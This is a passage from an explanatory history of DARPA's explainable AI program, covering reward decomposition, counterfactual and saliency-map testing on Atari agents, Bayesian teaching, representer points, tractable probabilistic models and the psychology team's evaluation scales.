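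*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), a paper from outside the team, adapts the conversion method to extract finite-state controllers from recurrent networks so that the controllers can be verified against formal requirements. Koul and Fern also co-wrote the DARPA-funded saliency paper, but that alone doesn't make the conversion method an output of the program.

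### Comparing actions by type of reward

Neither pixels nor state diagrams show what an agent stands to gain from an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used the fact that designers often build a reward by adding up several parts, such as a penalty for crashing and a cost for fuel. The agent normally receives only the total. If it receives the parts separately, it can learn an action value for each type of reward c, and these add up to the overall action value:

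$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts their values type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The following made-up figures are for a spacecraft that is about to land and can either fire its main engine or do nothing.

| Reward type | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −30 | +20 |
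| Landing bonus | 60 | 48 | +12 |
| Speed penalty | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Fuel cost | −25 | −3 | −22 |
| Tilt penalty | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | +12 |

The agent fires the engine because 14 is more than 2. With ten or more reward types, a full list of differences would be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues defined a "minimal sufficient explanation". Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 25 (22 + 3). The crash penalty alone (20) doesn't outweigh them, but the crash penalty and landing bonus together (32) do.

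The negative part shows why every advantage in that set is necessary. Without the landing bonus, its smallest advantage, the set would total 20. Fuel use alone, at 22, is the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 20. The explanation is therefore that the agent fires the engine because doing so makes a crash less likely and a safe landing more likely, and these advantages together outweigh the fuel used.

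The difficult part is learning the separate values correctly. An earlier method, called HRA, learned each one as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ that is best overall in the next state s′, and move every component towards the reward it would bring:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\big],\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

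The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The researchers proved that the components converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested a network version in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true values exactly. Its errors fell nearly to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

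The breakdown also showed what was wrong with the HRA agent. The agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it could still collect the gold later, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. It never went for the gold because the other components kept it where it was.

In the Lunar Lander simulation, the researchers were surprised to find that shaping rewards determined nearly all of the agent's decisions. Designers add these extra rewards to guide training, in this case for low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the ground. The breakdown also showed that HRA's network predicted large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative, because small early errors had compounded during training.

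There is more reason to consider these explanations faithful than most of the program's output, because the agent chooses its action by adding up the numbers they display. A number can be a bad prediction, as with HRA's gold, and still be a cause of the choice. However, the method has a narrower scope than saliency. It requires a reward with meaningful parts and an agent trained on them, and it doesn't show which features of the situation led the agent to expect a crash. The case studies were aimed at reinforcement learning experts rather than the end users DARPA had in mind, whom the team studied separately.

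The paper credits the same DARPA contract as Greydanus and colleagues' work. The idea has had a modest following. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both kinds of explanation and counts ten works that explain agents by their expected rewards, particularly by splitting those rewards into components.

### Critical states and Carnegie Mellon's project

A user who has to decide whether to trust an agent can't review thousands of its decisions. Sandy Huang and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2018 to show only critical states, those in which the agent's values or action probabilities indicate that the choice of action matters greatly. On an empty road, most small movements of the wheel lead to about the same result, but when a pedestrian steps out, braking is worth far more than any other action. Gunning and Aha cite this work for the Berkeley team's goal of appropriate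 trust. The method's main weakness is that the agent's own estimates determine which states are critical. If an agent fails to recognize a danger, the selection may leave out the state the user most needs to see.

Carnegie Mellon designed agents to be more explainable, for example by building the physics of rigid bodies into the network and by having the agent learn a model of its world, so that a user can view its plans. Gunning and Aha report that, for existing black-box agents, the team developed ways to describe an agent's behavior in words from its logs, detect anomalies, and identify the training data that most influenced a policy. They list demonstrations on Atari games, simulated vehicles and service robots, but give no measurements of how well the explanations worked. PARC, the third team that worked only on autonomy, developed explanations of a simulated drone's behavior and tested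 them on people.

### The Amidar agent that had memorized its moves

The Charles River team developed CAMEL (causal models to explain learning), a method that changes one thing in the agent's surroundings, holds the rest constant and records what the agent does. From many such experiments, it learns a causal model of what influences the agent's actions and turns that model into a short narrative.

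*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's work in the program. The researchers spent a week playing video games from the 1980s to find one that was challenging and strategically interesting, and chose Amidar. The player moves around a grid and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time, while five enemies patrol it. The team trained a DQN agent until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. The agent seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning off at the last moment.

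The team wanted counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have made the agent act differently. For example, an explanation might be that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going straight if the enemy had not been there. But the explanations made no sense because the agent didn't react consistently to the altered situations. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent rather than in their explainer.

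Researchers ran the game with fewer enemies or none, marked some segments as already covered, and moved the player to other parts of the board. The agent's score fell sharply every time. It had learned good moves for the situations it usually met, but no general rule for choosing a move. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, and who would not know what to do if the scene changed.

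For the tests in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, in which they could alter the board before play began. Covering one extra segment in advance, which brings the player slightly closer to finishing the level, could cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten. The agent did worst when they covered one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It often stood still until an enemy caught it. It also consistently overestimated the reward it would get in the altered games.

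The researchers trained new agents on each type of change to check whether the altered games were just harder. Agents trained with random starting positions earned 90% as much as the original agent did in the original game, and those trained with covered segments earned 77%. High scores were therefore still possible after those changes, and the original agent failed because of what it had learned. This explanation is less well supported for removing enemies, because even an agent trained without some of them earned only 14%.

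An agent given more varied training, with 50 random moves at the start of each game, did better than the original in every condition and earned almost twice as much on all the altered boards. Longer training slightly reduced the ability to cope with changes. "Memorized" therefore fairly describes the original agent, but not agents trained by reinforcement learning in general.

The Charles River team then compared three algorithms: DQN, PPO and MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. All three did well in the environment they had trained in and poorly in slightly different ones. The team varied the training using CoinRun, a platform game designed to generate many variants of itself. In CartPole, where an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the team used a much wider range of starting positions for testing than for training.

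| Test | DQN | PPO | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: success on new variants after training on 10,000 | 80% | 90% | Too expensive to run |
| CartPole: tests in which the agent balanced the pole for 500 steps | 82% | 92% | Between the two |

Of the three, MuZero was best at keeping the pole up for the first 50 steps, which was as far ahead as the team had set it to predict. Longer predictions would have required too much computing power. The CoinRun result repeated one that the game's designers had already published.

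The team then tried to explain the agent's brittleness. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) built a display for the game Amidar that plots the gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it then earned, along with the distance between the current state and the nearest one in training. The distance is measured in the network's second-to-last layer, where states that the network treats alike lie close together. The display also shows how the agent would do after changes such as moving the player, with a green border if it would earn more than 75% of its usual reward and a red one if less. This approach avoids inventing reasons for a memorized move and gives the user some warning of when the agent is likely to fail. But the software has to play each game to its end to calculate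 the prediction error, so it can't run live.

Both accounts acknowledge DARPA's funding. Witty and colleagues credit only an Air Force contract, but the team's retrospective presents their finding as the team's own.

### Testing claims drawn from agents' saliency maps

Researchers who used saliency maps to explain agents had rarely tested their explanations experimentally. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also tried to explain its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

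Atrey and colleagues recommended stating such claims so that an experiment could refute them. Each claim should identify a salient object, the representation the agent is inferred to have learned from its salience, and the behavior that representation produces. Researchers can then change the game itself, not just the pixels, and check whether the saliency map changes as it should if the claim is true. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims this way, using three kinds of saliency map, including Greydanus and colleagues'.

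In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel in a different place. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels in general.

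In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide around the board. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The score did affect the agent, as the saliency maps had suggested, but they gave almost no indication of when altering it would reduce the agent's reward.

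The last claim, based on the researchers' own impression from watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they get closer because the agent has learned to avoid them. Testing did not bear this out. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation was close to zero for all five.

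All three claims failed, but Atrey and colleagues had formed them by watching their own agents, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the 46 published claims. They also tested only two games and one type of agent. Nor do the results prove that the maps were unfaithful, since an accurate map of an agent that has memorized its moves should change in odd ways when the tunnel moves. The error lies in inferring a strategy from the map. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which an experiment must then test. The hint-pixel experiment fits that conclusion, since the maps correctly pointed to a cause that its researchers had planted and could therefore confirm.

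Jensen was on the Charles River team, whose retrospective relies on this paper. But the paper's acknowledgements list only the Air Force contract that also supported Witty and colleagues, so it is less clearly a product of the program than the team's own reports are.

### Which counterfactual to show

Druce and colleagues cite Atrey's experiments as a reason for building a separate causal model. A vision system takes in pixels, but when it misses a pedestrian, a useful explanation would be that it would have detected the person in brighter clothing. Changing one pixel at a time doesn't show whether clothing mattered. CAMEL's causal model therefore takes inputs in terms a person would use, such as the pedestrian's height, position and clothing color. Its outputs are the AI system's decisions or, for a game, the agent's actions. An explainer can query the model to find which changes would have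 led to a different action. In a later study with human players, the team used such models to explain an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II.

This solves the vocabulary problem but makes the explanation somewhat less faithful to the agent. The explanation describes the causal model, which only approximates the agent, and it can include only the concepts that people chose to put in. If a pedestrian detector depends on shadows and nobody listed shadows as a concept, the explanation will attribute the detector's output to something else or to nothing.

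Even with a perfect causal model, almost every action would have many correct counterfactuals, and a user with limited time can read only a few. Suppose an agent attacks three enemies with soldiers at 80% health. It might have retreated if there had been six enemies, if the soldiers' health had been 30%, or if there had been four enemies and the health had been 60%. Changes can also strengthen or cancel each other's effects.

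The team found no satisfactory rule for ranking the possible changes. Showing the smallest change first requires a common scale for comparing one more enemy with 20 points of health. Showing the change that involves the fewest factors would favor six enemies over four, even if six enemies never appear together in the game.

People also judge relevance by what they consider normal or expected. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy, in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Both counterfactuals are true and each involves a single change, but only the one about the gardener sounds like an explanation, because watering was the gardener's job. A causal model learned from experiments on an agent contains no information about whose job anything is. The team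 left automatic ranking as an open research problem.

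## Explaining by examples, simpler models and interpretable structure, 2017–2021

The Charles River team could generate many true counterfactuals but had no rule for choosing which few to show a user. A team at Rutgers University focused on that kind of choice. It explained classifiers by showing people a handful of training examples, and it looked for the set that would teach them the most.

### Bayesian teaching

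Bayesian teaching chooses examples to suit a particular learner. It tests small sets of examples on a model of that learner and favors the sets that lead the model to the same conclusion as the classifier. Patrick Shafto, who led the Rutgers team, had published the general method with Baxter Eaves in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016), three months before DARPA's call. The program paid to apply it to AI systems.

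The general formula is

$$P_T(D\mid\Theta)=\frac{P_L(\Theta\mid D)\,P_T(D)}{\sum_{D'}P_L(\Theta\mid D')\,P_T(D')}$$

Θ is the classifier's conclusion and D is a candidate set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that the simulated learner reaches that conclusion after seeing D. P_T(D) expresses any prior preference, such as for smaller sets, and the denominator makes the probabilities of all the sets add up to 1.

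Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, use a photograph of a barn that a classifier labeled "flagpole". Each candidate set contains two flagpoles and two barns. The learner's probability for "flagpole" is the photograph's fit to the flagpole pair, divided by the sum of its fits to both pairs. With made-up numbers and only three candidate sets, the calculation looks like this:

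| Set | Fit to flagpole pair | Fit to barn pair | Learner's probability of "flagpole" | Probability of choosing the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.6 = 56% |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.6 = 31% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.6 = 13% |

Set A might show flagpoles next to buildings, which would suggest to a person why the classifier went wrong. A real pair of categories has around 10¹¹ possible sets, so the researchers searched a random sample of a million.

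In an online test of the method, 631 people guessed which of two labels the classifier had given to each of 150 photographs, 100 of which it had misclassified. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw well-chosen examples and saliency maps.

| Photographs | Correct guesses, no explanation | Correct guesses, examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
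| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label a photograph as they would. Explanations made them more likely to expect a mistake, which helped because the classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the photographs. If the rates in the table held for other proportions of mistakes, explanations would improve people's guesses overall only for a classifier that is wrong more than about 36% of the time, which few people would use.

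The examples also contributed less than the maps. Showing people examples made no significant difference compared with showing none. Well-chosen examples helped more than random ones only when the classifier was right, while the maps helped people spot its errors. The team derived these maps by treating pixels as examples, which gave the same formula as RISE with differently shaped masks. But the maps explained a standard ResNet-50, whereas the labels came from a version whose last layer the researchers had replaced so it could learn from a few examples. The maps may therefore not have been faithful to the decisions people were trying to predict.

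This approach depends heavily on the simulated learner. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every explanation method has at least an implicit model of the learner, and that researchers can test this model if they make it explicit. In the photograph study, the simulated learner was an image network. It estimated how helpful a set of examples would be, and these estimates predicted people's success when the classifier was right but not when it was wrong.

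### The radiology study

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied the method to AlbuNet, a network that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays. AlbuNet estimates the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and a final step turns these estimates into a yes or no. The simulated learner was a copy of AlbuNet that learned this final step from four X-rays: a correct "yes", a correct "no", a false alarm and a miss. From 10,000 random sets of four, the researchers used one that made the learner almost certain to give AlbuNet's answer.

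The participants, seven radiology residents and a medical student, correctly predicted AlbuNet's answer on an average of six out of eight X-rays after seeing the examples, along with saliency maps for all the images. The study did not measure how well they could predict its answers without explanations. The saliency maps also directly showed the pixel-by-pixel estimates from which AlbuNet computes its answer, so participants could probably read much of the answer off the maps.

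In a second task, participants saw AlbuNet's answer and decided whether they would certify AlbuNet for similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 trials where its answer was correct and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. This is some evidence of appropriate trust, but the results did not differ reliably between trials with both examples and maps and trials with only a map. In 16 of the 25 wrongly certified cases, participants said they agreed with AlbuNet, so the explanation had not corrected their misreading of the X-ray.

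DARPA presented the work more favorably. In his slides, Turek describes it as a collaboration between Rutgers and GE Healthcare and reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. That result is less impressive if the map revealed most of the algorithm's answer. Folke and all three co-authors were at Rutgers, and both Rutgers studies credit the same DARPA agreement.

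### Representer points

Rutgers chose examples for their effect on a person. At Carnegie Mellon, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the training examples behind a network's own score. They proved that, under certain conditions, the score is exactly a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$\Phi(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,f_i^{T}f_t,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(x_i,y_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}$$

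Φ(x_t) is the network's score for a class on the new image x_t, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The list f_t contains the features the network computes for that image just before its last layer, and f_i is the same list for training example i. Multiplying the lists element by element and adding up the results measures their similarity. L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), n is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer. The weight α_i is large in magnitude if a small change in example i's score would still change its loss considerably.

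The proof uses the fact that training settles where no small change in the last layer's weights would reduce the total of loss and penalty. At that point, the effects of the penalty and the training examples on the weights cancel out, so the weights are a weighted sum of the training features. Multiplying this sum by the new image's features gives the formula.

Suppose the class is "antelope". If a training photograph of an antelope has a weight of 0.4 and a similarity of 10, it adds 4 to the score. If a photograph labeled "zebra" has a weight of −0.25 and a similarity of 8, it subtracts 2. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

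Ordinary training seldom brings the last layer to the required balance, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. The researchers therefore retrained only the last layer of a finished network, with the penalty, to reproduce the original outputs. On a network for small color photographs, the whole procedure took less than a minute, and the correlation between the old and new outputs was almost 1.

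In the method's best example, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest inhibitory examples included the same four training photographs. At least some of these showed antelopes with a zebra or an elephant but were labeled only as the other animal. The researchers concluded that the network had learned from such labels to suppress "antelope". They suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image, but did not report retraining the network to see whether the errors disappeared.

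Retraining matters because it is what influence functions, the main alternative, try to predict. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to ask how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

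The two gradients measure how the losses on the training example z and the test example change with the network's weights θ. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how quickly the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights change. Koh and Liang checked the predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing training examples one at a time and retraining. The actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones.

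A representer value, by contrast, is one training example's share of the score the network has already given. It doesn't predict how the score would change if that example were removed from training, since removing it could also change the features in every earlier layer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) adds that it is unclear how to use representer points to explain the loss on a test example, which influence functions can do.

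In return, representer points are much faster to compute than influence functions. For the small photographs, scoring all the training examples for one test image took 0.1 seconds after a one-time setup of 7 seconds, while influence functions took 267 seconds on average. Influence functions also failed on over 30% of the test images, giving every training example a value of zero. This can happen when the network is so confident that its loss is nearly flat.

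The method is fast because it uses only the last layer, a choice two of its inventors later criticized. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) found that different examples share so much of the last layer's logic in text classifiers that their large influences mostly cancel out. Removing the examples with the highest scores often changed the model's behavior little. The weighted sum therefore accurately represents the final calculation but explains little about how the network learned its features, a limitation that later work on tracing outputs to training data had to address.

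The 2018 paper credits the company Zest Finance and a DARPA contract without naming the XAI program. Gunning and Aha list improvements on influence functions among the Carnegie Mellon team's results, so the paper probably came out of the program.

### Probabilistic models with exact answers

The University of Texas at Dallas and its partner UCLA started from tractable probabilistic models, which allow explanations to be calculated. A probabilistic model describes how likely every combination of facts is, so in principle it can answer any question about them, such as how likely an activity is given the objects in view. But the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact, which often makes exact answers impractical to compute. A tractable model has a restricted structure that keeps the calculation short.

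A cutset network, one of the Dallas team's models, combines a decision tree with simple Bayesian networks. The tree splits the data by the values of a few variables. At the end of each branch, a small network describes the remaining variables, each of which depends directly on at most one other.

Take a made-up model of cooking videos that first splits on whether a knife is present, which is true of 40% of clips.

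| | Knife present (40%) | No knife (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of chopping | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a cutting board if someone is chopping | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a cutting board if nobody is chopping | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A camera sees a cutting board, but something blocks the view of any knife. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

- Knife and chopping: 0.4 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.252
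- Knife and no chopping: 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.036
- No knife and chopping: 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.027
- No knife and no chopping: 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.057

They add up to 0.372, so the probability of chopping is (0.252 + 0.027) / 0.372 = 75%. Specialists call the most likely combination, here a knife and chopping, the most probable explanation. XAITK's catalog lists both kinds of query among the uses of the team's cutset network library.

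Probabilistic circuits generalize this design. A circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that starts from simple probabilities. An addition mixes alternatives, like the two branches above, and a multiplication combines parts that have no variables in common. Under these rules, one pass through the circuit gives the exact probability of the known inputs, even when others are missing. Finding the most probable explanation exactly also requires that at most one alternative in each addition can apply to any complete set of facts. The library Juice, the UCLA group's contribution to the toolkit, learns such circuits from data.

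These answers are exactly faithful to the model, because the same calculation produces the prediction and the explanation, but the model may be wrong about the world. If the true chance of chopping depends jointly on the board, the knife and the cook's posture, a small cutset network needs more splits to capture it, and every split leaves less data in each branch. With video, some component must also first turn pixels into facts such as "knife". If that component is a neural network, its mistakes stay unexplained.

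The restrictions can therefore reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. Gunning and Aha describe plans to recover some of it by training the models specifically for prediction and by combining them with neural networks. They give no accuracy figures, so their account doesn't show how the Dallas system's accuracy compared with that of a purely deep-learning system.

### And-or graphs and a model of the user

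UCLA also led its own team, under Song-Chun Zhu, which built on his earlier work on and-or graphs. In these graphs, an "and" node breaks something into parts that must all be present, and an "or" node lists alternatives. An "and" node for a person drinking might have a hand, a container and a raised arm as its parts, and an "or" node for the container might list a cup, a bottle and a can. A graph with four parts and three alternatives for each can represent 3⁴ = 81 arrangements with only 12 descriptions of parts.

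To interpret a scene, the system picks one alternative at every "or" node. The result, called a parse graph, shows the scene's spatial parts, the order of events and what causes what. The team demonstrated the system on video from a network of cameras, on robots in virtual reality and on self-driving cars in a driving game.

A separate program, the explainer, answered the user's questions in a dialogue by finding the relevant part of the parse graph. It could explain at three levels:

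- Composition: the system reported drinking because it saw a hand, a cup and a raised arm.
- Cause: the cup is now empty because the person drank from it, and would otherwise still be full.
- Utility: a robot fetched water rather than juice because it expected the person to value water more.

The explainer also kept an estimate of the user's beliefs, including beliefs about the system itself. If a user already knew that the camera could see the hand but thought it had missed the cup, the useful reply was to point to the cup. This partly addresses Charles River's ranking problem, because the user's beliefs help determine which true statement is worth making. But the explainer has to infer those beliefs from the conversation, which can introduce new errors.

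The parse graph shares a weakness with named units. It shows how the system combined the hand, the cup and the arm, but deep networks supplied the underlying features. A user given an explanation that begins with "I saw a cup" can't tell whether the network responded to the cup's shape or to the table under it.

### Mimic learning

The Texas A&M team kept the deep network and trained a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it. Users can then read the simpler model's rules. The simpler model learns from the deep network's outputs instead of the original labels. If the deep network gives a news story a 0.8 probability of being false, the simpler model is trained to predict 0.8, which contains more information than the label "false". LIME also fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs, but only around a single input, whereas the Texas A&M kind of model usually has to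 cover all inputs.

The team used the system on data from sources including Twitter, Facebook and news websites. Gunning and Aha report that it interpreted its detections effectively and remained competitive in accuracy, but they don't give figures for either claim or for how often the two models agreed.

The rate at which the two models agree matters most for faithfulness. If they agree on 95% of stories, then for one story in 20 the simple model's explanation is for an answer the deep network did not give. Even when they agree, they may use different evidence. The deep network may rate a story as unreliable because of its writing style, while the simple model does so because of the website's name.

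### Does accuracy trade off against explainability?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, whose rule lists DARPA had cited as a promising approach, argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it. A perfectly faithful explanation, such as a mimic that always agreed with its deep network, would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary. She therefore recommended that people use a model they can read from the start for decisions with serious consequences.

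DARPA had assumed that this would usually reduce accuracy. Gunning and Aha illustrated the assumption with a chart that places neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. They described the chart as "notional", and it contains no measurements. Rudin reproduced the version from DARPA's call for proposals and called it fictional, objecting that its axes had no scale and that it referred to no particular dataset.

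Rudin's main evidence came from tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal or medical records. She said simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data after it has been carefully prepared. For example, a list of three short rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted new arrests in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. She also argued that readable models can end up more accurate in practice, because people notice and fix errors in the data.

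This is strong evidence against a universal trade-off, but it is less informative about the photographs, video and game screens that most of DARPA's teams worked on. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. For images, Rudin used a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training data, and its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. Such a network is easier to follow than most, though its measure of similarity is still learned.

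By the end of the program, DARPA had also moved away from the idea of a strict trade-off between explainability and performance. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues still saw a natural tension between the two, but reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that training a system to explain itself gives it additional guidance, which can help it learn better representations of the world, though they acknowledged that this might not always be true.

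The program's results moderately support that claim. Turek's main example is Guided Zoom, but its gain came from a second network, and the method did not train the first one to explain anything. The BBN team's work supports the claim better, since a question-answering network improved on a difficult test after being trained to rely on the same image regions as people. Rutgers researchers rebuilt AlbuNet's final step to suit Bayesian teaching, and the new version was 90% accurate, compared with 86% for the original. However, Berkeley's driving controller became slightly less accurate when the researchers made its attention easier to read.

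All of these cases compare one deep network with another. They show that adding explanations to a deep network need not make it worse, but they don't test Rudin's claim that a readable model can often replace it. The program had planned a broader test in its evaluation framework, under which teams were to measure their models against the best non-explainable systems. Turek's closing slides give such accuracy figures only for Guided Zoom. They still include the trade-off chart, with the program's new techniques added, and still label it "notional".

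## Testing explanations on people, 2018–2021

The teams had to test their explanations on people, because a model's accuracy doesn't show whether its explanations help anyone. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked out what the teams should measure.

### The psychology team's model of explanation

The team included Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. They finished a first literature review in February 2018. A year later, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) added nearly 200 references and a section on experiments with people.

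The review draws on philosophy, psychology, linguistics and the history of AI programs that taught or explained. One of its points, from the study of conversation, is that people expect a speaker to tell them only what they need to know, so a system that explains something its user already understands may make the user doubt that understanding. Mueller and colleagues also urged AI researchers to report their experiments as psychologists do, with details of the participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions.

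Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out the team's model of how explanation works:

1. Instruction in how to use an AI system gives the user a first, rough mental model of the system and the task.
2. Explanations that are good, and that satisfy the user, improve this mental model.
3. A better mental model leads the user to trust the system appropriately and to perform better with it.

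These steps are hypotheses, and the team knew of evidence that they can fail. In older experiments, for example, people could control a simulated industrial plant well while misunderstanding how it worked.

The team never built the predictive computational model DARPA had asked for. Gunning and colleagues write in their retrospective that this proved "a bridge too far", and that the team delivered descriptive models instead. They don't explain why, but the team's own work suggests a reason. Hoffman and colleagues argue that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user knows, needs and is trying to do. For example, one user might want to know what the system will do next, while another wants to know how to avoid its failures. A model that predicted the effect of an explanation would need this information about each user, and the theories in the review were not precise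 enough to turn it into numbers.

### Scales and checklists

The team's measurement tools had more success. Researchers who did not build the system use the goodness checklist to judge an explanation on qualities such as clarity and precision. Users who have worked with the system fill in the satisfaction scale, rating how far they agree, for example, that the explanation seems complete, has enough detail, and lets them judge when to trust the system.

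The team defines satisfaction as how much users feel they understand. This can differ a lot from how much they actually understand, because people tend to overestimate their grasp of complicated systems.

The early evidence for the satisfaction scale was thin. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people rated each of nine statements as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues converted the ratings into agreement scores between −1 and 1, citing a threshold of 0.50. The scores averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but only 0.43 among people with doctorates. The team considered the results good enough for a sample of that size. Many raters found the statement about irrelevant details confusing.

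Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where about 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

With so few people, however, the result was not statistically significant. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one, was just under 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. (The printed test statistic, 0.455, doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point.) The researchers had also made the bad explanations sparse, partly irrelevant and partly wrong. A scale that can detect such explanations may still miss one that is fluent, detailed and unfaithful. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless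 concluded that the scale was valid, and other researchers have since discussed it. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), for example, covers it alongside the team's measures of goodness, curiosity and trust.

Users fill out the curiosity checklist to indicate why they want an explanation. For example, they may want to know why the AI did not make some other decision, or what they missed when its action surprised them. Their answers can help determine what a system should explain. Hoffman and colleagues warn that an explanation can suppress curiosity, for instance by overwhelming people with detail, and so leave a wrong mental model uncorrected.

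The team drew on older research for ways to measure users' mental models. Researchers can ask users to predict what the system will do, draw a diagram of how it works, or find the mistakes in a flawed explanation. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because the results may not match. In one earlier study, people who drew adequate diagrams were no better at making predictions.

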